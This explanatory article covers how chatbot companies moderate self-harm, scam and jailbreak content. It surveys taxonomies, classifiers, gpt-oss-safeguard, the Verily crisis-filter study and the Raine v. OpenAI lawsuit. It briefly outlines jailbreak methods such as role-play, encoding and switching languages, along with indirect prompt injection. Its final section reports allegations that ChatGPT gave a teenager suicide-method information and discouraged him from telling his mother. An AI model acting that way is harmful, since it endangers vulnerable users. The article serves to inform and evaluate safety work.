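# How chatbot products moderate self-harm content, scams and jailbreaks

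## What a chatbot product moderates, and with what tools

Chatbot moderation means keeping a conversational AI product from producing certain kinds of content and responding well when a user's words suggest that someone is in danger. The companies that run consumer chatbots, including OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, use written rules, training that shapes how the model answers, software that scores conversations for signs of harm, and staff who review difficult cases. The practice grew out of social media moderation, which deals with posts that users write for other people to see. Chatbot companies moderate private conversations in which their own product writes the replies. They can change a reply before anyone reads it, and they are responsible for what it contains.

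### The classes of content

Moderation starts from a list of harmful content classes, the categories of content that a product's rules restrict. There is no agreed list, but a company policy and a public taxonomy give a fair idea of the range. The policy is OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026. The taxonomy comes from *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), written for MLCommons, a nonprofit association that builds AI benchmarks. AILuminate is a safety test for general-purpose chatbots. It gives a product 12,000 prompts, split evenly across 12 hazard categories, and grades it from Poor to Excellent by the share of its replies that stay within the rules. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the association has run 109 models through its family of AILuminate tests.

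| Class | OpenAI | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Bans promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | A category of its own, with the same three subjects |
| Fraud | Bans deceit, fraud, scams, spam and impersonation | Part of "nonviolent crimes", with theft, drugs and hacking |
| Violence | Bans threats, harassment, terrorism and violence | "Violent crimes", against people or animals |
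| Sexual content | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content; no general ban on adult material | One category for sex-related crimes, another for pornography and erotic chat |
| Child sexual abuse | Bans it in every form and reports it to a national centre | A category of its own; information passes, a description of abuse fails |
| Hate | No separate line, though the ban on violence covers hate-based violence | A category of its own: demeaning people for sensitive personal characteristics |
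| Weapons | One ban for conventional and mass-casualty weapons | Mass-casualty weapons apart; illegal firearms under "nonviolent crimes" |
| Illegal goods | Bans illicit activities, goods and services | Part of "nonviolent crimes" |

Rules differ most on sexual content involving consenting adults. A reply that contains pornography fails the AILuminate test, but testers may leave this category out. Ghosh and colleagues call sexual content a contextual hazard because it is harmful in a product for children but may be a wanted feature elsewhere. OpenAI forbids sexual material that involves minors or reaches them, but has no general ban for adults. This does not oblige ChatGPT to write erotica, since OpenAI sets the model's behaviour in a separate document, the Model Spec. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits all sexually explicit content, including erotic chats.

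AILuminate and OpenAI also differ, less obviously, on hate. A paragraph that demeans a religious group without urging violence fails under AILuminate. An OpenAI reviewer would have to treat it as harassment or conclude that no rule covers it.

Everyone agrees on banning fraud, but they disagree about how to categorize it, which affects what a grade means. AILuminate's score for nonviolent crimes combines scams with arson, drug-making, labour trafficking and hacking, so a chatbot could write scam letters fairly readily and still do well in the category. Anthropic instead describes fraud at length, naming phishing, websites that mimic legitimate ones, forged documents and pyramid schemes.

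Much of this comes from a difference in what is judged. Ghosh and colleagues instruct their annotators to evaluate the chatbot's reply and to use the prompt only as context. OpenAI regulates what people do with the service, so its list also includes real-money gambling, academic dishonesty and facial recognition databases. Nobody could spot most of those from a reply alone. The same is true of fraud, because a polite email asking a customer to confirm an account number is routine or criminal depending on who sends it.

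The two lists are nearly the same on self-harm. Both prohibit the chatbot from encouraging or enabling suicide, but neither requires it to help a user at risk. A flat refusal passes under AILuminate because it enables nothing, yet a person who has just described a plan to die needs more than a refusal. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the wider aim that ChatGPT should show local crisis resources, encourage the user to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases direct them to emergency help. A list of forbidden content cannot express that duty, so a company has to write it down elsewhere and test for it separately.

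### Why a jailbreak is not on the list

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its rules forbid. The user might set up a role-play, disguise the request in a code, or switch languages halfway. The result might be a scam script, advice on self-harm, or instructions for a weapon. Each of those already has a place in the table, so jailbreaks are not a separate kind of content.

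OpenAI and Anthropic both treat jailbreaking as a violation in itself. OpenAI bans "circumventing our safeguards", and its explanation of account warnings lists attempts to bypass safeguards separately from harmful content. Anthropic puts jailbreaking under abuse of the platform, along with evading a ban and paying with stolen cards.

MLCommons (2026) criticises earlier jailbreak tests for grouping attacks by their outcome, and proposes sorting them by how they manipulate the model, with each attack in exactly one category. Sorting by method is more useful to anyone repairing a model, because two attacks that both produce a drug recipe may need quite different fixes, and a single role-play trick may produce both hate speech and malware.

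There is evidence that jailbreaks work across the classes. In *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested models on prompts from AILuminate, first unaltered and then with known jailbreak techniques applied, and used the same automated judge to mark both rounds. They call the fall in the share of acceptable replies the Resilience Gap, so a model that drops from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 percentage points. Of 39 text models, 35 received a lower grade under attack, and the average safety score fell by 19.81%, MLCommons reports. The decline was spread broadly over the 12 hazard categories, which is what one would expect if the attacks weaken a model's general tendency to refuse rather than its handling of any one subject.

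Those figures date from October 2025 and cover only models with downloadable weights, so they are a poor guide to the best current products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026 and found that what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker varied more than a hundredfold. Price now seems a better measure than whether a model can be jailbroken at all. MLCommons adopts the wording of a draft international standard under which developers can make jailbreaks rarer and less damaging but cannot prevent them completely.

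Indirect prompt injection is a separate problem from jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker. In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Content rules are of little help against it because the attack may steal private data (data exfiltration) without involving any forbidden text.

### The layers, in order

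Any single safeguard misses something, so companies combine several. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one such combination in unusual detail, and OpenAI's public documents describe a similar one.

The written policy comes first because the later layers enforce it. Anthropic works with outside specialists in fields such as terrorism, child safety and mental health to identify areas of concern, then tests the policy and the model's answers with difficult prompts. Before the 2024 US election, it did this with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, to learn when Claude might give voters outdated information. In response, Anthropic added a banner pointing people to an authoritative source, and Claude continued to answer questions about elections.

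Developers then train the model to follow the policy. OpenAI first filters child sexual abuse material out of the training data, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). Developers later teach the model which requests to decline and how to handle those it should accept with care. Anthropic consulted ThroughLine, an online crisis support specialist, so that Claude would neither refuse to engage with users who discuss self-harm nor misread what they mean. Before release, Anthropic tests the model on clear violations, ambiguous cases and long conversations. Other models grade the answers, and people check the grades. This testing can reveal problems that training cannot fix. When Anthropic examined a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launch, it built new detection methods and a way to switch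 the tool off for suspicious accounts.

Training alone leaves a chatbot vulnerable to jailbreaks because the same model both writes the answer and controls whether to refuse. The next layer is the moderation classifier, a model that scores text for a class of harm. It is either separate from the chatbot or reads the chatbot's internal signals, and it may score what the user types, what the chatbot writes or both. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once during a conversation, each a version of Claude instructed or specially trained to detect one type of violation. OpenAI applies classifiers to text, images and audio. The volume of material limits how elaborate classifiers can be. Anthropic's must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, without costing too much or interfering with harmless use.

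Hash-matching, an older and simpler tool, detects known images of child abuse. The software computes a short fingerprint of an uploaded file and compares it with a database of fingerprints of known material. A match is rarely in doubt, but the method cannot recognise new images, so OpenAI also uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026.

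Once a classifier has flagged something, the company can change the response the user sees. The mildest intervention, which is invisible to the user, is to add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before the user's words. Anthropic can do this to steer the reply away from working malware, for example. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply altogether. OpenAI has used a router to send sensitive parts of a conversation, such as signs of acute distress, to a model better suited to them. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company may also warn the user, block the answer or prevent the user from sharing the chat.

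In account-level enforcement, the company judges an account or group of accounts by its pattern of use over a longer period. Anthropic uses a technique it calls hierarchical summarisation. Software summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together for behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. Sanctions range from a warning to closure of the account. OpenAI also bans other accounts that belong to the same person and tries to prevent new ones.

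The number of bans is hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, against the 690,000 that Anthropic (2025) reports for the same months a year earlier. The newer figure covers breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries as well as the usage policy, and one spammer with a script can register many accounts, so the increase does not show a sixteenfold rise in harmful conversations. Anthropic (2025) also reports about 35,000 appeals, of which about 1,000, or roughly 3%, succeeded. This is not an error rate for bans in general, because people banned by mistake may not appeal, and fraudsters may appeal even when the ban was correct.

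Human review is the last layer on the list, but in practice it often comes between a flag and a serious sanction. According to OpenAI, its trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because an automated system may pick up a signal but miss the intent behind it. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation, or pass it on for deeper investigation against structured criteria. Passing a case to a human reviewer, a chosen contact or the authorities is called escalation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It may notify parents when its systems and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. Users can appeal against enforcement, and OpenAI promises in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) to reverse the sanction if the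 appeal succeeds.

### How good is a classifier?

Everything after training depends on flags, so it matters how often the flags are right. A classifier typically gives each case a score, for example between 0 and 1, and the product acts on scores above a threshold the company picks. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. A false positive is a harmless case that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful cases but also more harmless ones, so recall goes up and precision usually goes down.

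People who meet these measures for the first time tend to assume that a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% error rate on harmless cases must be right most of the time. For rare harms it is wrong most of the time. Take 1,000,000 conversations, in 0.1% of which the user is truly at risk of suicide (the figures are invented for the arithmetic). That makes 1,000 conversations at risk and 999,000 harmless ones. With 90% recall the classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the harmless ones, which is 9,990. Altogether there are 10,890 flags, and

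precision = 900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%.

About eleven of every twelve flagged users are in no danger. They may be novelists, nursing students, or people worried about a friend. This happens because the base rate, the share of cases that are truly harmful, is low. If 1% of the conversations were at risk instead of 0.1%, the same classifier would produce 9,000 true flags and 9,900 false ones, and its precision would be 48%. A company therefore cannot assume that precision measured on a test set, where perhaps half the examples are harmful, will hold on live traffic, where hardly any are.

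Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens next. Suppose the product shows a helpline number. Eleven people see a banner they did not need, which costs them a moment's irritation, and one person sees it who might use it. The trade is worth making as long as the banner does the person at risk more than eleven times as much good as it does each of the others harm, and with a life possibly at stake that is not a demanding condition. (It does get harder if users see the banner so often that they stop reading it.)

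No sensible company would close accounts or call the police on the raw flag. If it closed the accounts, eleven people would lose a service they may depend on, and the closure may do nothing useful for the one person who is in danger. If it called the police, it would disclose private conversations to the state, and the eleven would find officers at the door because of something like a short story.

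There are two ways to raise precision. One is a stricter classifier, but to get half its flags correct while keeping 90% recall, it would have to cut the share of harmless conversations it flags from 1% to 0.09%. The other is a second check. If human reviewers confirm 90% of the true flags and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, 810 true cases and about 500 false ones remain, and precision rises to 62%. However, recall drops to 81%, and at five minutes a case, reviewers need some 900 hours to read the 10,890 flags from every million conversations. This is the practical reason for graduated responses, with minor, reversible actions on the automated flag and drastic ones only after a person has looked.

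Safety testing involves the same tradeoff. Goel and colleagues describe thresholds set to avoid passing harmful replies as safe, even if that means marking some harmless ones as unsafe. The automated judge in their jailbreak test had a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%, which MLCommons itself considers too high for high-stakes decisions.

Recall is also harder to check than precision. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a sample of the flagged conversations, but to estimate recall they have to find the cases the classifier missed among the unflagged ones. In the example above, a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten people at risk. When a company reports how many flags it confirmed, the public learns little about how many people it overlooked.

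### Message, conversation or account

A classifier can also score each message instead of the whole conversation. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, then a harmless conversation of 50 user messages has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. A product that acted on any single flag would therefore wrongly act on many long, harmless chats. Raising the threshold until these false flags disappear would make the classifier miss some harmful chats, because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a message that looks harmless alone can belong to a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. The AILuminate grades don't measure how well systems detect such patterns, because Ghosh and colleagues test one prompt and one reply at a time and leave hazards that build up over a dialogue to future versions.

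The right unit to moderate, such as a single message or a whole account, depends on the harm, and so does how the product should treat its user. Someone in a suicidal crisis is hardly an opponent, even if they hide it or present it as research for a novel, but a scammer is. Each of a scammer's draft letters may look like ordinary correspondence until somebody sees the four hundred others from the same account.

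| | Who is harmed | Is the user an adversary? | Where the signal lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | The user | Usually not, though some conceal their intent | Sometimes one message; often the conversation, or several over time |
| Scams | Third parties who receive the messages | Yes | Mostly the account, or a group of linked accounts |
| Jailbreaks | Depends on the content that the user obtains | Yes, towards the safeguards, even when the motive is curiosity | The message or the conversation; repeated attempts show in the account |

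## Gpt-oss-safeguard: how a written policy becomes a decision

To build a moderation classifier, people usually label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a policy, and training adjusts the model to match their labels. The classifier is not given the policy. Gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, takes the policy as input every time it makes a decision, so a company can change its rules by editing the policy text.

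The model comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b (roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters), and anyone may download and run it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it is a public version of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts. OpenAI has since added ready-made policies for the public model on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

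### From policy to label

The developer puts the policy in the system prompt and gives the model the content to judge, which can be a user's message, a chatbot's reply or a whole chat. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four parts, in this order: instructions on what the model should do and what form its answer should take, definitions of the key terms, criteria that separate violations from acceptable content, and a few short examples of each.

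The model then writes out its reasoning, working through the rules that might apply and any exceptions. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. After reasoning, the model gives its label in a separate part of the output. The label can be a single digit (1 for a violation, 0 for none), the code of the rule the content breaks, or a code with a sentence or two of explanation. The company's own software determines what happens next.

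A reviewer can read the reasoning to find out why the model flagged something, which is hard to tell from a score alone. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning may include invented material that does not reflect the developer's policy, so a sensible-looking explanation doesn't prove that the label is right.

OpenAI says that the model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but that those of 400 to 600 tokens, about a page of text, worked best in early testing. It also found that putting several policies in one prompt makes the model slightly less accurate on each.

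### One policy, three wordings

Take an invented self-harm policy with three rules:

1. Flag a message if the writer says they may harm themselves.
2. Flag a message if it asks for a method of self-harm.
3. Allow research, fiction and concern for another person, unless rule 1 or rule 2 applies.

The table shows the labels for three harmless messages under this policy and under two others that differ only in the condition in rule 1. The labels are what a careful reader would conclude from the wording, not output from the model.

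| Test message | "the writer says they may harm themselves" | "someone may be at risk of self-harm" | "the message mentions suicide or self-harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher: "Which questionnaires do studies of suicide risk use?" | Allow | Allow | Flag |
| Novelist: "In my novel, a widower tells his sister he has thought about suicide. How might she reply?" | Allow | Unclear | Flag |
| Friend: "My friend told me she has thought about suicide. What should I say to her?" | Allow | Flag | Flag |

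Under the second wording, the model flags the friend's message because a real person may be in danger. It should flag the novelist's message only if "someone" includes a fictional widower. The policy doesn't define "someone", so the model has to interpret the word and may interpret it differently for another novelist's message. Replacing "someone" with "a real person" would remove the ambiguity.

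A company might want to flag the friend's message so that it can offer advice on supporting a friend. But if the flag triggers a response that assumes the writer is suicidal, that response will be wrong for the friend. The better policy would give worried friends their own label. OpenAI's sample policy on spam makes a similar distinction, with one label for what a text contains and another for what the user is asking the chatbot to do.

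The third wording flags all three messages, because rule 1 now covers any mention of the subject and takes priority over rule 3. Reversing the priority would let all three through, but it would also let through a message from a person in danger who says the question is for a novel. No wording removes that tradeoff, but the policy can state which rule takes priority, as OpenAI's guide advises. The guide also tells developers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", and to send ambiguous cases to a human reviewer.

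### Classifiers with fixed categories

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that developers can call from their own software, uses fixed categories instead of a developer's written policy. It takes text or an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Three cover self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, statements of intent by the speaker, and instructions or encouragement. There is no category for scams. The closest is "illicit", which covers advice on how to commit illicit acts, and a finished phishing email doesn't contain such advice.

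For each of the three test messages above, a developer would get three self-harm scores. The developer could set a different threshold for each category, but couldn't instruct the classifier to flag a statement of intent and not a message from a worried friend, except where OpenAI's categories already separate the two. Changing what the categories cover requires new labelled examples and more training. OpenAI also warns that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, and that developers may have to recalibrate their thresholds when OpenAI upgrades the model behind the endpoint.

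That model dates from September 2024. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) rates it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly its precision averaged over every level of recall, with 1 being a perfect score. The model scores 0.841 for self-harm in general and 0.826 for intent, but only 0.673 for instructions, the second-lowest score among the 13 categories. This weakness matters because instructions are what a chatbot most needs to avoid giving.

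Llama Guard 4, the current version of Meta's moderation model, falls somewhere between the two designs. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies that it writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the categories violated, rather than a score for each category. It has 14 categories, nearly all from the MLCommons taxonomy, and their descriptions are in the prompt, where a developer can rewrite them. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) did this to test Llama Guard 4 on the rules of Bluesky, a social network. However, Meta trained the model on the original categories, so it may not follow new ones as well.

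Newer models are more deliberately built to combine these designs. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that has built-in categories but also accepts a custom policy, and can either reason before answering or answer immediately.

### Cost, speed and accuracy

The most detailed recent comparison comes from a competitor, the AI company Reflection. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) presents the company's classifier, Iris, which gives 14 category scores in a single pass and writes no text. Its developers tested it against seven other models on 3,195 user requests and 4,338 chatbot responses.

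The table includes gpt-oss-safeguard at its highest reasoning effort and Qwen3Guard, another model with built-in categories, in its stricter mode. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high. The last column gives each model's recall when it may flag at most 5% of safe items. In each pair of figures, the first is for requests and the second is for responses.

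| Model | Tokens written per item | Compute, relative to Iris | F1 | Recall at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0 | 1.0 | 88.8% / 89.0% | 78.6% / 93.2% |
| Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1,758 | 3.0 | 76.5% / 67.9% | 66.1% / 35.4% |
| Gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 875 | 3.2 | 74.7% / 64.7% | 62.3% / 31.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 12 | 2.8 | 78.4% / 73.9% | 43.2% / 66.3% |

Threefold compute is a moderate price, but the delay is harder to accept. A model writes its tokens one after another, so at an assumed 100 tokens a second, 1,758 tokens would take nearly 18 seconds. Few users would wait that long for each reply. Low effort cut the smaller model's reasoning to 146 tokens, but its recall on requests fell from 66.1% to 40.6%. (The two runs used different software builds, so the shorter reasoning may not explain the whole drop.)

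OpenAI limits the compute and delay by running small, fast classifiers first in areas such as self-harm, and sometimes by running Safety Reasoner on a reply after the user has begun to see it. Safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches. *LPG* (2026) tries to shorten the reasoning. Its model first writes down what the user seems to want, then examines only the relevant rules.

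The table shows a recall of 35.4% on responses for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with a 5% limit on safe responses flagged. By default, the model flags 10.1% of safe responses, so it needs a higher threshold to meet that limit. But after a model reasons to a verdict, its scores tend to be close to 0 or 1, whether or not the verdict is right. This makes it hard to remove false flags without also losing correct ones. With a limit of 10%, its recall on responses is 67.4%.

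The test favoured Iris considerably. Reflection wrote the policy, trained Iris on it and built the test around it, with language models supplying the response labels. Gpt-oss-safeguard had to apply all 14 categories from a prompt, and OpenAI says this kind of use reduces accuracy. The comparison shows what a company can gain by training a classifier for a settled policy. Reflection used 60,361 labelled records to do this, and another 106,978 with scores from a larger model. If the policy changed, the owner of Iris would need new training data, while the owner of gpt-oss-safeguard would only have to edit the written policy. Fixed categories alone don't guarantee accuracy. Qwen3Guard, whose categories differ from Reflection's, missed more than half of the harmful requests at the 5% limit.

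OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard models. In OpenAI's test, which supplied several policies at once, the larger model got 46.3% of cases right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning, a far larger model. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because a case counted as right only if the model gave the correct label under every policy. For example, a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would score about 48%. On a public set of moderation examples with single verdicts, both sizes reached an F1 of 82.9%.

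Rankings vary between tests. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports an overall F1 of 90.5 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 90.3 for its own model, which chooses when to reason. For a company choosing between the designs, how often its policy changes and how much labelled data it has probably matter more than a few points of F1.

### The Verily study of crisis messages

General-purpose classifiers treat self-harm as one subject among many. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a specialised filter does better. Verily Life Sciences, a health technology company, built the filter by giving a GPT-type language model detailed clinical instructions, so it works more like gpt-oss-safeguard than like the moderation endpoint. The filter first decides whether a message shows a mental health crisis and then names the type.

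Real crisis messages are too sensitive to share freely, so the researchers had language models write 1,800 simulated messages. Half described crises, with 100 messages each for abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse, violence towards others and mixtures of these. The other half were ordinary health messages about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet. Many had spelling mistakes, abbreviations or emojis. Two licensed clinicians independently labelled every message as crisis or non-crisis. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.99 (1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance), and settled their disagreements by discussion.

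For an external test, the researchers took 794 human-written messages from the suicide and self-harm part of Aegis, NVIDIA's safety dataset. Half of the messages involved a crisis. Two clinicians checked the existing labels and changed 55 of them, or 6.9%. The researchers then ran the Verily filter, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and NVIDIA's NeMo guardrail on both sets.

| System | Simulated: recall | Simulated: harmless messages flagged | Aegis: recall | Aegis: harmless messages flagged |
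|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI endpoint | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.3% |

On the simulated messages, the Verily filter missed nine crises out of 900 and the endpoint missed 523. Part of the gap arises because the endpoint has no category for neglect or psychosis. It caught 9.7% of the neglect messages and 20.8% of the psychosis messages. On suicide, which it does cover, it caught 67.5%, while the Verily filter correctly identified 94.4%. The endpoint's result probably still holds, since its model has not changed since 2024. The Verily filter was less reliable at naming the type of crisis, and got at least one type wrong in 88 of the 898 messages it flagged.

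Verily's filter did worse on the external test. It still missed very few crises, but it flagged 14.1% of harmless messages, and the three systems' false positive rates did not differ significantly. NVIDIA's guardrail may have had an advantage here because NVIDIA had trained it on Aegis messages. Crises are rare in real traffic, so the extra false positives greatly reduce the share of flags that are correct. Nelson and colleagues calculate that if 2% of messages were crises, 72% of the filter's flags would be correct at the error rates from the simulated set, but only 12% at those from Aegis. They conclude that people must review the alerts.

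Simulated messages can't show how people in a crisis write. In this set, 91.1% of the crisis messages expressed the danger directly, but the share among real messages is unknown. The two clinicians' near-perfect agreement suggests that most cases were easy. The harmless half was easier still, because a question about an insurance bill looks nothing like a suicide threat. The set has no category for the people who are hard for a chatbot to classify, such as the researcher, the novelist and the worried friend. Text written by language models may also be unusually easy to classify for a filter that is itself a language model.

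A deeper problem is that the labels record a clinician's judgment of each message, and a simulated message has no real writer whose condition could confirm that judgment. Nelson and colleagues note that even with real patients, clinicians detect crises only slightly better than chance. The study also used single messages in English, so it could not test for risk that emerges over a long chat. Verily paid for the study, and eight of the nine authors work there and hold equity, including the two clinicians who labelled the simulated messages. An independent test on real conversations would be much stronger evidence than another high score on this dataset.

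### Languages, long conversations and unfamiliar benchmarks

Llama Guard 4 provides the clearest evidence of a language gap. Meta's model card, as hosted by NVIDIA, lists its recall on chatbot responses as 69% in English and 43% on average across seven other languages, including Hindi, Thai and Spanish. It also wrongly flagged only 3% of safe responses in those languages, compared with 11% in English, so it seems to flag less of everything outside English. These are 2025 figures from Meta's own test set. A company that set its threshold on English chats could easily miss more than half of the violations in Thai without noticing.

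OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but with exam questions rather than moderation tasks. At high effort, the smaller model scored 81.9% in Spanish and 52.6% in Yoruba. A model will presumably misread more messages in a language it understands less well, though these scores don't measure how many. The newest comparison, by Ovalle and colleagues, covered only English.

Evidence on long conversations is also thin. Ovalle and colleagues trained Iris on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and found no decline in its performance on conversations of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. This is encouraging, but Iris scores one message at a time, with the earlier ones as context, so the result does not show that it can detect a pattern that builds up slowly.

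When a guard model is tested on a benchmark that its developers didn't build, some of its apparent errors are disagreements about the rules. Ovalle and colleagues had two language models compare the labels in ten public test sets with Reflection's policy. Both judged that the label conflicted with the policy for about 16% of items, most of which had been labelled harmful. On the Aegis requests, removing such items raised the F1 of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b from 73.3% to 90.7%, and that of Iris from 80.1% to 94.5%. The two judges were also among the models being compared, so removing items that both misread would have inflated their own scores. Still, a change of that size means that a public benchmark score is a poor guide to how a guard model will perform under a particular company's policy. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to label a sample of their own conversations and use it to choose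 thresholds.

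## Raine v. OpenAI: a system that flagged messages and did not step in

A classifier protects a user only if the product does something useful with its flags. The best-known lawsuit about this concerns Adam Raine, a California high school student who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death. On 26 August 2025 they filed *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., Complaint* (2025) in San Francisco against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They expanded it that October in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., First Amended Complaint*, which contains the fullest public account of what OpenAI's moderation software recorded, though it gives only the family's side and has not been tested at trial.

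The family's claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. For strict liability, the Raines would have to show that a defect in ChatGPT's design or warnings caused the death, but not that OpenAI was careless. They want damages and a court order for better protection of minors and other vulnerable users.

### What the family alleges

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and numbness, and in December he wrote that he found it calming to know suicide was possible. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods from January 2025. Between 22 March and 4 April he told it about four suicide attempts. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he get help or medical attention, but it always continued the conversation. It once replied that he was wise, for now, not to open up to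 his mother. In his last days it offered to help him write a note to his parents.

According to the amended complaint, OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image during these months and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with confidence above 50% and 23 with confidence above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The product also held information beyond any single message. Its memory feature had stored Adam's age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline", and by March he was spending almost four hours a day on ChatGPT.

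If the weekly number of flags had climbed steadily from two or three to 20, the total would be only a little over 200, so some weeks probably had far more than 20 flags, or the count includes ChatGPT's replies as well as Adam's messages. The passage also gives no source for the scores. People who sue a company rarely have its internal records at the start, and the Raines attribute at least one score to OpenAI's public moderation endpoint, so their lawyers may have run the chats through it afterwards. If so, the scores would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not that an alert appeared inside the company while Adam was alive.

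The Raines also cite OpenAI documentation that lists the endpoint's accuracy on self-harm as up to 99.8%. Few messages involve real risk, so a classifier that never flagged anything could be just as accurate. The endpoint missed many of the crisis messages in the Verily study.

### Flags without a response

The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, even though ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of copyrighted books and once declined to make him a picture of a public figure. These refusals show that OpenAI could block particular answers. They are weaker evidence that it could be expected to end whole conversations, because ChatGPT offered Adam other help when it declined to make the picture. ChatGPT also did not answer every question about self-harm. The family's account includes replies that gave crisis resources, followed by replies that gave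 Adam what he had asked for.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the family sued, helps explain why so many flags might lead to no intervention. OpenAI had human reviewers look at conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else. For self-harm, the company described supportive replies, referrals to crisis lines and automatic blocking of replies that broke the rules, but no human review. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police because it considered the conversations uniquely private.

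If that description is complete, a correct self-harm flag could still never reach a person. Privacy is a good reason not to call the police, but a weaker reason for not having a trained reviewer look at an account with several reported suicide attempts. OpenAI has since added ways to alert a parent or a chosen contact.

### Scores that were too low

A product that acted only on scores above 50% would not have acted on 196 of the 377 flagged messages, and with a 90% threshold that number rises to 354. On the night he died, Adam uploaded a photograph of his preparations, which the Raines allege scored 0% for self-harm. Yet ChatGPT's replies in the same exchange acknowledged what he was asking about, so the chatbot had detected meaning that the classifier missed.

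OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that it had failed to block some content it should have blocked, usually because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". The company was adjusting its thresholds to fix this. That helps with a message that scores 40%, but no workable threshold catches a picture that scores zero. A picture may score that low because the software assesses it without the messages the user wrote in the preceding weeks.

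The confidence score estimates how likely a message is to belong in a category, not how severe the case is. A plainly worded remark about a passing thought of self-harm years ago can score higher than a vague message from someone in immediate danger. To rank cases by urgency, a company needs to judge separately whether the user has described a thought, a plan or an attempt.

### One message at a time

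The Raines allege that OpenAI had technology to analyse whole conversations for growing distress, and that this analysis "would have revealed" clear warning signs in Adam's case. The wording suggests that nobody ran it on his conversations. They also blame the Model Spec, which they say required ChatGPT to assume the best about users' intentions and not to ask what they meant. They argue that ChatGPT therefore treated each new request as innocent, whatever had come before.

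On the last night, ChatGPT's replies referred back to plans Adam had mentioned before, so the product had the earlier information. The alleged failure is that his history shaped the conversation's tone but did not make its limits stricter.

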